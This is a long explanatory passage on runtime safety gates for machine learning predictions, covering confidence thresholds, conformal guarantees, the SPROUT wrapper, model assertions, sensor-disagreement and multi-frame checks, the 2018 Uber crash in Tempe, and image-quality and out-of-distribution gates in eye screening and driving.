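Requests that match none of the 150 intents are a separate problem. With a threshold that kept errors on valid requests near 5%, the gate accepted 31% of Jev's predictions for these requests. For Kev-9B it accepted 1.5%, but it also accepted fewer valid requests, 61% compared with 92% for Jev. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced Jev's 31% to 19.5% and left the share of valid requests accepted about the same. Engineers therefore still need to test out-of-scope requests separately.

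### Choosing thresholds from data

Engineers can also choose thresholds by deciding how many missed hazards they can tolerate, which requires neither numerical penalties for errors nor calibrated probabilities. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli do this in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* for a detector of attacks on a car's internal network. They treat missed attacks as the direct danger and false alarms mainly as a loss of availability, so the gate refuses only "no attack" answers.

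The program starts with no refusals and counts the missed attacks in a set of labelled examples. If there are too many, it marks a range of scores as a grey area, where the gate gives no prediction. It then widens this range step by step, each time at whichever end removes more missed attacks, until the remaining share of missed attacks is tolerable.

Two imaginary classifiers illustrate the idea. They have identical error counts on 76 examples, so the usual accuracy figures would not show any difference between them. Each gives seven "no" answers, of which three are missed attacks. The first classifier spreads the misses over all three scores that lead to a "no", and the second gives them all the same score. If missed attacks are limited to 1% of all examples, neither classifier may miss any, because 1% of 76 is less than one. The gate then has to refuse all seven "no" answers from the first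 classifier, but only four from the second.

The 1% limit is easy to misread because it is a share of all examples, not of attacks. In one of the datasets Gharib and colleagues used, only 3.3% of the records are attacks, so a detector could miss almost a third of them and still meet the limit.

Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, aim to accept no wrong predictions. For each class, they average the probabilities that the model gives in its correct predictions, then set the threshold at the distance from this average to the closest wrong prediction. The gatekeeper accepts a new prediction only if it is closer to the average than that. This rejects every known error, but a future error could be closer and be accepted. The researchers tested the method only on two standard sets of small images.

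### What a guarantee covers

A threshold that gave a 5% error rate on one sample may give a higher rate on the next, especially if an engineer tried many thresholds and kept the best. Rafe and Das used Learn-then-Test, one of the methods that account for this. They fixed 50 candidate thresholds in advance and tested each on labelled examples. A candidate passed only if results as good as its own would be very unlikely with a true error rate above 5%. Because 50 candidates have 50 chances to pass by luck, the limit on that probability was 0.2% for each candidate instead of 10%. Even a threshold with no errors would have to accept at least 122 examples to pass.

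The lowest threshold that passes guarantees, with at least 90% confidence, that no more than 5% of the predictions the gate accepts in future will be wrong. This guarantee greatly reduces coverage. On intents, the gate accepted 52.8% of Jev's predictions instead of 93%, with an actual error rate of only 0.9%. On workflows, it accepted 8.3%. For most of the other models, no threshold passed on workflows, so a gate with this guarantee would refuse all their workflow predictions.

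Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. To build the sets, an engineer records the probability that the model gave to the correct label in each of many labelled examples, then finds the threshold that about 95% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for the sample size. For a new input, the set includes every label whose probability reaches that threshold. A gate can accept the prediction if the set has exactly one label and refuse it otherwise.

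The 95% guarantee covers all the sets together, so fewer than 95% of the accepted predictions may be right. Suppose that in a two-class problem, 200 of 1,000 inputs get both labels and the other 800 get one label each. The sets with both labels can't be wrong, so if 5% of all sets are wrong, all 50 errors are among the 800 accepted predictions, an error rate of 6.25%. An engineer who needs to limit errors among accepted predictions should use a method that controls that rate directly.

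Both guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the future inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell which came from which. A new camera, a change of season or an attacker can break this assumption. So can using a thousand consecutive frames from one video, which contain much less information than a thousand separate scenes. The guarantees also hold only on average, so a gate with 5% errors overall may have 1% by day and 20% at night.

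### SPROUT: many measures, one bit

The gates described so far rely mostly on one score. SPROUT, the safety wrapper that Zoppi and colleagues published in 2023, computes nine uncertainty measures and combines them to decide whether to accept or refuse a prediction. It needs the training data, the input and the classifier's output, but not access to the classifier's internals.

| Measure | What it checks | Importance | Extra time |
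|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | How many input values are outside their usual range | 3% | Low |
| Maximum likelihood | The probability of the top class | 3% | None |
| Entropy | How evenly the probabilities are spread | 4% | None |
| Bayesian uncertainty | How sure a simple statistical model is about the input | 1% | Low |
| Combined uncertainty | Whether a second classifier agrees, and how sure it is | 19% | Medium |
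| Multi-combined uncertainty | The same check with several classifiers, averaged | 39% | Medium to high |
| Feature bagging | Whether decision trees trained on different parts of the data agree | 29% | Medium |
| Neighbour agreement | Whether the classifier gives the 19 most similar examples the same label | 0.4% | High |
| Reconstruction loss | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the input | 2% | Low |

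Zoppi and colleagues used three groups of classifiers for the multi-combined measure, so SPROUT produces eleven numbers for each prediction. A random forest of 30 decision trees turns these numbers into a yes or a no. To train it, the researchers ran eight classifiers on 29 datasets, computed the measures for more than 13 million predictions, and labelled each prediction right or wrong. Because the forest's only inputs are the eleven numbers, engineers can reuse it on a new problem. They still have to fit most of the measures to the new training data.

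The importance figures show how much the forest relied on each measure. The three measures that use other classifiers account for about 87%, while the classifier's own probabilities account for only 6%. The probabilities can still be useful despite their low share, because the top probability and the entropy contain much of the same information, and a forest tends to split importance between overlapping measures. They also take almost no computation.

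The random forest also has a built-in threshold. It normally outputs the more probable verdict, so it refuses a prediction when an error seems more likely than not. By Chow's rule, this threshold suits a system in which a refusal is half as bad as an error. It would be far too lenient with "no" answers at the railway crossing. An engineer could set a lower threshold on the forest's estimated probability of an error instead of using its final verdict.

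The researchers tested SPROUT on 1.8 million predictions from four datasets that they had kept out of the forest's training. Two of the results show how much its performance can vary:

| Share of all inputs | Logistic regression, SDN20 | Decision tree, UNSW |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before SPROUT | 22.6% | 14.8% |
| Wrong and accepted | 0% | about 7.4% |
| Refused | 22.6% | about 12.4% |
| Right and accepted | 77.4% | 80.2% |

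Both datasets contain records of network attacks. On SDN20, SPROUT refused every wrong prediction and almost no correct ones. On UNSW, it refused half of the wrong predictions, but about 40% of the predictions it refused were correct, which lowered the share of correct, accepted outputs from 85.2% to 80.2%. About 8.4% of the predictions it accepted on UNSW were wrong. Across all eight classifiers and four datasets, accepted errors stayed below 10% of inputs, although some classifiers had error rates of up to 40% on their own.

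The perfect result on SDN20 is probably less impressive than it looks. Logistic regression is a simple method, and some of the classifiers SPROUT used to check it were much stronger. If these were nearly always right, their disagreement with the logistic regression would expose almost every error, but the engineer could then have used one of them as the main model. The decision tree on UNSW may be the more realistic case, since several of SPROUT's checks also use decision trees and could make the same mistakes.

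Khokhar and colleagues have since developed separate versions of SPROUT for supervised tabular classifiers, unsupervised tabular classifiers, and image classifiers. Several of the original measures are poorly suited to images. The confidence intervals and the Bayesian measure treat pixels as independent, the search for similar examples is slow and unreliable, and the autoencoder works poorly on complex images. So although SPROUT can wrap almost any classifier, engineers still have to choose measures for their type of data and train a forest to match.

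## How can a gatekeeper tell that a prediction is implausible?

A gatekeeper can compare a prediction with information that the model didn't use, such as the size of real doors, a road map, another sensor's readings or the previous second of video. This can expose errors that the model made with high confidence, which a threshold on the confidence score would miss. But a wrong prediction that fits this information will still pass.

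### From a fact to a rule

To keep the car in Packt's example from braking for a false traffic light, an engineer could give its safety cage this rule:

*Refuse a traffic light if the map shows a motorway at the car's position and no signal within the next 200 metres.*

The classifier can't apply this rule itself because it has only the camera picture. The cage also needs the car's position and a map that includes road types and signals. If the position is off by 15 metres, the software may place the car on a motorway when it is really on a service road alongside, and the cage then refuses a correct red-light prediction. Road crews also put up temporary lights that no map shows. An exception for roadworks would solve that problem, but it would also let through false detections in the same places.

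The rule can't catch a false light in a town, where lights are common, or a red light that the model reports as green. Each of these errors needs its own rule. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that translate the official highway code into logical tests, and another that learns from data how large a detected object usually is at each place in the image. They also warn that models with built-in domain knowledge take a lot of expert work for each new task and seem to raise more false alarms. Separate rules probably have the same drawbacks.

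Businesses use similar rules. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an alert that goes off if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. Engineers often record such rules only in chat messages or personal notes. If the company later changes its prices, the share may shift for a good reason, and whoever receives the alert may not know why the threshold is ten percent.

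### Physical limits

*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) describes a robot that finds its way around by looking for doors, room labels and signs. The robot's software accepts a door only if it is 0.5 to 2.5 metres wide and 0.5 to 3 metres high, and a directional sign only if it is 35 to 50 centimetres wide and 20 to 50 centimetres high.

To apply these limits, the software needs the object's distance, which a depth camera supplies. An object's real width is its width in pixels times its distance, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 900 pixels, an object 90 pixels wide and 4 metres away is 40 centimetres wide, so it could be a sign. If the camera wrongly measured the distance as 8 metres, the calculated width would be 80 centimetres and the gate would refuse a real sign.

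The narrow size limits may explain why the robot can use a confidence threshold of only 3% for signs, compared with 30% for doors. But a size rule can't catch a poster the same size as a sign. The developers set no size limits for people, who can have very different outlines when they sit down or stand behind something.

A prediction can also identify an object correctly but locate it too inaccurately to be useful. Racing drones can estimate their position from the frames they fly through. The software in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) discards a detected frame if it is too near, too far away or probably behind another one. It also discards a frame whose outline is more than twice as wide as it is high, or more than twice as high as it is wide, because a steep viewing angle makes the corners hard to locate.

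### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential general method for writing such checks. Programmers have long used assertions, which are short tests of whether a program's values make sense. A model assertion is a function that applies this kind of test to a machine learning model. It takes the model's inputs and outputs and returns zero if it detects no problem, or otherwise a number that rises with the problem's severity.

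For checks over time, the developer supplies two functions and a time limit. One function gives each output an identity, for example by labeling the boxes around the same car in successive frames "car 12". The other lists what should stay the same, such as the car's class. With a limit of one second, a car may appear or disappear, but it may not disappear and return within one second.

Kang and colleagues tried six assertions on traffic video, driving data, television news and heart recordings. For each assertion, they picked 50 flagged outputs at random and checked by hand whether the model had made a mistake.

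| Assertion | What triggers it | Lines of code | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object disappears and soon returns | 18 | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 18 | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 14 | 100% |
| Agree | Camera and laser scanner detections don't match | 11 | 98% |
| Heart rhythm | The diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 23 | 100% |
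| News | A presenter's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 7 | 100% |

The line counts leave out shared helper code. With that code included, the longest assertion is 60 lines. In the other 12% of cases in the "appear" row, the model's detections were right, but the check linked boxes incorrectly between frames, treating one object as two or confusing it with another.

These are good results for such short programs. But even if all 50 flags are correct, the true rate of false flags could be as high as about 6%. The percentages also don't measure how many errors the assertions missed, so nobody can calculate a safety gain from them.

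The assertions caught errors that a confidence threshold would have accepted. In the traffic video, some wrong boxes had higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes. For flicker, the researchers had to average the confidence of the boxes in neighbouring frames, because a missing box has no score.

A check for flicker finds an error too late to stop it live. If a car is missing from frame 2, the software can identify the gap only when the car returns in frame 3, and by then the next stage has already received frame 2. The delay doesn't matter if engineers use the flagged frames for training. Kang and colleagues retrained their video detector on 1,000 frames, most of them flagged for flicker, with automatically corrected labels. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

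### When two sensors disagree

The agreement check compares detections from a camera with those from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Kang and colleagues illustrate it with a function that counts the LiDAR boxes that overlap no camera box. The function doesn't count camera boxes that have no LiDAR match, so it would miss a phantom car that only the camera model reported. A full check has to compare in both directions, and even then it can't catch an object that both models missed.

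*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) tested a comparison of this kind on a Volkswagen ID.3. Researchers fixed a poster of a car to a box and put it along the test car's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR model found no vehicle. When the poster entered the safe zone that the software calculates around the car's path, the monitor raised a flag. The LiDAR model had correctly found no vehicle, but a box in the road is still an obstacle, so adopting the LiDAR model's result could have been dangerous.

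According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), disagreement between sensors shows that something is wrong but not always which sensor is at fault. The paper suggests checking which sensor's output departs from how the scene was developing. A fixed preference for one sensor is less reliable. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed about 400,000 labelled objects and found that the better sensor depended on the type of object rather than its distance. LiDAR had no advantage for small objects at close range, so a rule that trusts LiDAR for nearby objects would work poorly for them.

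### Three detections in five frames

A common check over time accepts an object only if the model detects it in at least 3 of 5 frames. Suppose the model detects a real object in 90% of frames and reports a false object at a given place in 1% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of confirming a real object is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991, or 99.1%.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five detections. There are 10 ways to choose which three frames have a detection and 5 ways to choose which four do. Replacing 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.1 with 0.99 gives about 0.00001, so the gate confirms a false object about once in 100,000 windows of five frames. The gate appears to improve both the detection rate and the false detection rate.

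The assumption of independence is doubtful, because many false detections have a lasting cause. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) studied reflections that make LiDAR show a "ghost" person behind a glass wall. With ordinary processing, a detector reported a pedestrian for 67.9% of the ghost reflections. Because the glass stays in place, the ghost may well still be there a tenth of a second later.

Suppose one false detection in ten persists through all five frames. That is 10% of 1%, or 1 in 1,000, and these cases pass any rule that counts frames:

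| Detections needed | Real objects confirmed | False objects, independent frames | False objects, one in ten persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (no check) | 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

When errors are persistent, requiring all five detections brings almost no benefit over requiring three of five, and it loses about 40% of the real objects. Assuming that errors are independent would make the stricter rule seem extremely safe.

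Misses also persist from frame to frame. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), whether a model detects an object depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A distant black car, for example, can absorb much of the laser light. Suppose the model misses 8% of objects in all five frames and detects the rest in about 98% of frames. The average detection rate is still 90%, but the 3-of-5 rule confirms about 92% of real objects instead of 99.1%.

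Engineers therefore can't calculate the error rate for a sequence from the error rate for single frames without knowing how errors cluster, and the clustering may change with the weather. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, connects the two rates with a separate formula for each set of conditions.

Confirmation also takes time, because the third detection comes at least two frame intervals after the first. At 10 frames a second, the minimum delay is 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second (45 mph) travels 4 metres. At 2 frames a second, the minimum delay is 1 second, and the car travels 20 metres. If we again assume independence, the chance of confirmation is 73% by the third frame in which the object is visible and 95% by the fourth.

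It makes sense to choose the window in seconds and then convert it to frames, as *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) did to identify computer faults whose effects on object detection last long enough to be dangerous. The researchers estimated a critical reaction time of about half a second, which is 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and counted an error as persistent if it appeared in 10 of those frames. The indoor robot requires 3 detections in its last 20 frames (about 1.3 seconds), which is easier to meet but would be slow for a car.

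Checks that compare predictions over time can miss a consistent error indefinitely. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), the researchers shifted every object away from the car by a constant distance. Their plausibility checks raised false alarms less than 0.5% of the time but could not detect the shift, because each object's history remained consistent. A separate check against the sensor data, using a grid with 20-centimetre cells, caught more than 90% of 0.4-metre shifts.

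### Newer checks over time

A gate has to decide which detections belong to the same object before it can count them. The software in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) links each object to the nearest detection of the same class in the next selected frame, and keeps an object through a gap of up to two selected frames. It accepts a speed estimate only if the object's movements just before and just after the current frame agree. The selected frames are half a second apart, so a live system would have to wait that long for the later one.

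Other checks consider how an object moves. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a drone that tracks people and checks their movement after correcting for its own. On 4,200 frames without people, the verifier reduced false detections from 0.34 to 0.16 per frame. At a stricter confidence threshold, it reduced them from 0.012 to 0.004. Raising the threshold removed far more false detections than adding the verifier did, but it may also have removed more real ones, which can't be measured on footage without people.

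Engineers can write more complicated rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "the pedestrian has been at least 3 metres away for the past two seconds". Checking such a rule against camera images usually requires another learned model to detect the pedestrian and estimate the distance, and that model can also be wrong. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid this step by writing rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a neural network represents images. A rule might require that the camera's view never become too similar to pictures of a forbidden area. But the gate then depends on the network representing similar places with similar numbers.

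*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) keeps the explicit quantities and uses conformal prediction to limit the error in estimating them. One calibration covers a family of rules, so engineers can change the rule without retraining the monitor. The guarantee held in a test on Waymo driving data.

Missed objects are harder to catch, because a rule about outputs has nothing to examine if the model never detected the object. TRIM, a monitor for LiDAR detectors, checks the detector's internal activity over several frames for signs of a miss. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested it on 6,019 frames, 918 of which had at least one missed road user in the area ahead of the car. With the threshold set to catch 95% of those frames, the monitor also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the frames with no miss, compared with 81.8%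 for a version that used single frames. That is about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones, too many for a car to brake at every alarm.

In this test, the detector's own confidence was worse than random guessing at identifying frames with a missed object. Those frames usually contained more objects, so the detector was likely to assign very high confidence to at least one of them.

### The crash in Tempe

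A fatal crash shows how a check against false alarms can delay a correct response. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
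|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

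The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. But each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

A 3-of-5 rule can fail in the same way if it counts each class separately. Suppose five frames in a row give "vehicle", "other", "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". No class appears three times, so the gate confirms nothing, although the model detected something in every frame. A safer gate would link detections by position and confirm an obstacle, even if it does not confirm a class. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

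At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

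The operator received no alert when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software then sounded an alert but planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation suggests that the one-second delay was only part of the problem. If the car had braked at a full 0.71 g from the moment the delay began, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay. Recognising her earlier would have made much more difference. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and braking at less than 0.3 g would have stopped it in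 time.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the delay with a refusal to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because the combination removed layers of protection. Uber later allowed the system to brake as hard as permitted in that situation too. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

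## What can a gatekeeper beside the model learn from the input data?

A gate that receives only the input can check whether the data is complete, readable and similar to the model's training and test data. It can refuse inputs that no model could classify reliably but, like a gate before the model, it misses wrong answers to normal-looking inputs.

### Missing fields, types and ranges

The simplest checks use a schema, which is a list of what each field in a record should contain. An online shop whose model sets prices might use this one:

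| Field | Rule | A value that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product number | Must be present | Empty |
| Items in stock | Whole number, 0 or more | "N/A" |
| Weight in kilograms | Between 0.01 and 50 | 2,000 |
| Category | One of 40 known names | "Labtops" |

The weight of 2,000 could come from a supplier who has started sending weights in grams. Rules like these run quickly, need no machine learning and are easy to explain, but they accept any wrong value inside the permitted range. If the supplier switches to pounds instead, a 2-kilogram laptop arrives as 4.4 and the gate accepts it.

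Writing the rules by hand is tedious when a model uses hundreds of fields, so Google automated much of the work. *Data validation for machine learning* (Colyer, 2019) summarises Breck and colleagues' paper on the system. The software examines existing data and proposes a schema, which an engineer corrects and approves. It then compares each new batch with the schema. If something doesn't match, the engineer has to decide whether the data is broken or the schema is out of date, because a new product category triggers the same alert as a misspelt one. In 2019, hundreds of Google's product teams were using the system on several petabytes of data a day.

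Google also released the validation library as open source, as Colyer notes in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. The guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, lists problems the library can help find, including a mismatch between how engineers prepared the training data and how the live system prepares its inputs. For example, a model might have learned from images with pixel values between 0 and 1, while the live system sends values between 0 and 255. The predictions may then be worthless even though each image looks fine to a person, but a range check would find the fault on the first image.

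### One record or a whole batch

Some faults are visible only across many records. If a thermometer gets stuck at 20°C, each reading is plausible, but 500 identical readings in a row are not. Engineers therefore also compare batches of data to look for drift, a change in the data over time.

The comparison needs a sensible measure of change. Suppose laptops made up 30.0% of a shop's orders yesterday and 30.2% today, with a million orders each day. A standard significance test would put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about 1 in 500, so it would raise an alarm over a change that hardly matters. Breck and colleagues instead measured the largest change in any category's share, here perhaps 0.2 percentage points, and let engineers set a limit for it. If the limit is 5 points, the software raises no alarm.

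A batch check can't show whether a single prediction is safe to use. One laptop with a wrong weight barely changes the average weight across a million orders, so the batch passes and the shop still sets a wrong price. A batch can also fail because a tenth of its records are faulty, but the failure doesn't show which predictions to refuse. A gatekeeper for individual predictions therefore needs to check individual records. A failed batch check is a reason to investigate or to stop the whole pipeline.

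A drift alarm also doesn't show what caused the drift. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. Visits from younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case nothing is wrong. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format without telling the team. All three causes can produce the same statistics, so an engineer has to check campaign dates, error logs and market news to tell them apart.

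Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 studies and found that monitoring at companies is often still ad hoc, and that badly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that engineers suffer from alert fatigue. They recommend recording what engineers know about the surrounding system in a form that other teams can reuse.

One kind of drift, which Leest and colleagues call concept drift, does not show in the input data. Suppose a model estimates the price of flats from their size, age and location. If prices rise by 20%, the model's estimates will be too low, even though the flats themselves have not changed. Only the true sale prices can reveal this, and they may arrive months later.

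### Sensor faults and image quality

Software can check images with simple measurements, even though they have no fields for weight or category. If many pixels are at maximum brightness, the sun may be blinding the camera. If neighbouring pixels hardly differ anywhere, the picture is probably blurred, and if they differ greatly everywhere, it is mostly noise. A frozen camera can pass all these tests because its last picture may be sharp. The gatekeeper has to compare successive pictures or check their timestamps to find that fault.

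The remedy for a poor image depends on its cause. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish sensor faults, such as stuck or shifted pixels, from changes in the environment, such as snow, fog or darkness. Changing the sensor's settings or switching to a backup may fix a sensor fault, but a second camera of the same type won't help much in fog.

### Eye screening with three possible answers

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early enough. The device IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for more than mild retinopathy. Its possible outputs are "refer", "do not refer" and "image quality insufficient", and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. According to *Artificial intelligence in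 retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

The device has separate algorithms for quality and diagnosis. The quality algorithm checks four photographs for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether they show the right part of the retina. Within seconds, the operator learns whether the pictures are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and can then try again. This gate runs before the diagnosis, but it uses the same information as a gate running beside the model would.

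Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the device in ten primary care offices. The regular staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. Expert photographers took a separate set, which a specialist centre graded. For the 852 people with a complete grading, the results were:

| Device's answer | Disease | No disease |
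|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Do not refer | 25 | 556 |
| Image quality insufficient | 10 | 23 |

The trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (the share of people with the disease whom the device refers) and a specificity of 90.7% (the share of people without it whom the device does not refer). Both figures are statistically adjusted and exclude the 33 people whose photographs the gate refused.

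Ten of those 33 people (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of everyone else, so a refusal was not a sign of healthy eyes. If a clinic treated refusals as "do not refer", it would find 173 of the 208 people with the disease (83%), below the trial's target of 85%. If it referred all 33 people instead, it would find 88%, and 86% of the people without the disease would still avoid a referral.

Nobody can calculate the gate's safety gain from these results, because the trial doesn't report how the diagnostic algorithm would have classified the refused photographs. The device gave a wrong answer for 90 of the 852 people (10.6%), all of whom had photographs that passed the quality check. The experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the device's, so in some of the 25 missed cases the damage may have been outside the device's picture, where a quality check can't detect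 it.

The gate also refused far more often than the final rate of 4%. About 35% of participants needed at least one retry, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. Cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, made both more likely. The low final rate therefore depended on having time, eye drops and staff willing to try again.

Ordinary clinics may lack all of these. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system for the same disease. They found that the system's quality thresholds conflicted with the pictures staff could take with limited resources. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in a Thai study, and mentions poor lighting among the problems. A refusal there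 could bring back the delay the system was supposed to remove. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reported that patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

The Thai figures are for images, while IDx-DR's 4% is for patients after retries. The difference matters because a patient needs several good images. If each of four images independently has a 10% chance of failing, 34% of patients will have at least one bad image.

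The photographer's skill probably also has a large effect. In a comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. A clinic with a high refusal rate might gain more by training its staff than by loosening the threshold.

Later studies often don't separate refusals from other results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 31.5% of 7,651 Thai patients were referred because of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A clinic can't tell from this combined figure how much work the gate creates. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* is more helpful because it analyses the results both with and without poor-quality images. The software produced many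 false positives either way, so a stricter quality gate would not have fixed this.

### Outside the stated conditions

A sharp image can still come from a situation the system was not meant to handle. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. These limits are part of the device's operational design domain, and software can check them in the patient's record before anyone takes a photograph. The check matters when a clinic extends the device to new patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes a study at a German diabetes hospital that was open to every inpatient with diabetes who agreed to take part. Under the FDA's limits, a gatekeeper would have to refuse any of them already diagnosed with retinopathy.

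Cars can use similar rules. If a driving system is meant only for motorways in dry weather and daylight, the gate can check the road type against a map, rain with the wiper sensor and brightness with a light meter. These sources don't depend on the camera model, so they can reveal a problem that makes all its predictions unreliable. But someone has to decide how much drizzle counts as rain, and most cars have no separate instrument for fog.

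The stated conditions also can't cover everything that might appear within them. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures and then shown people in winter coats, and a truck lying on its side. On a dry road in daylight, these scenes would pass every rule about the operational domain. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, another eye disease. The device returned "do not refer" for six of them. This was correct for a device built only to find retinopathy, but a patient might take it to mean that the eye was healthy.

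Engineers can't write a rule for every unexpected input, so an out-of-distribution detector learns what the training data looks like and refuses inputs that differ too much from it.

### Rebuilding the input

One kind of detector uses an autoencoder. If the network has learned only from familiar inputs, it should compress and rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

Imagine two thermometers in the same room that normally agree. An autoencoder that can store only one number learns to store their average and uses it for both readings:

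| Readings | Stored number | Rebuilt readings | Error in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C and 21°C | 20.5 | 20.5°C and 20.5°C | 0.5°C |
| 20°C and 35°C | 27.5 | 27.5°C and 27.5°C | 7.5°C |
| 90°C and 90°C | 90 | 90°C and 90°C | 0°C |

With a limit of 2°C, the gate refuses readings of 20°C and 35°C, which reveal a broken thermometer. But it accepts two readings of 90°C because they agree. So an unfamiliar input can have a small error if it follows the same pattern as the training data.

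A variational autoencoder reduces this problem by also measuring how unusual the stored numbers are. In the example, 90 would be far outside the usual range. A gate for a car's camera could work like this:

1. Engineers train the autoencoder on several thousand pictures of familiar roads.
2. For each new picture, the software combines the rebuilding error and the unusualness of the stored numbers into one anomaly score.
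3. Engineers compute the score for familiar pictures that they kept out of the training, and set the threshold above, say, 99% of these scores.
4. The gate refuses any picture with a score above the threshold.

About 1% of familiar pictures will then be refused by design, and step 3 needs no examples of unfamiliar ones.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, trained a variational autoencoder only on driving-simulator pictures of sunny motorways. Its scores perfectly separated new pictures of sunny motorways from pictures with fog and pictures of city streets. City streets were harder to distinguish than fog because their scores were closer to those for sunny motorways.

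This is a good result on an easy problem. The simulated motorways all looked much alike, and real weather changes gradually. The experiment also had no object detector, so it can't show whether refusing the foggy pictures would have prevented any errors.

### Distance inside the model

The other approach uses numbers that the model already computes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that can only label objects as cars, trucks, cyclists or pedestrians, so it may label a deer as a car with high confidence. The detector tries to catch this error by checking whether the network's raw scores for the deer resemble its scores for real cars. Other versions use numbers from an earlier layer of the network.

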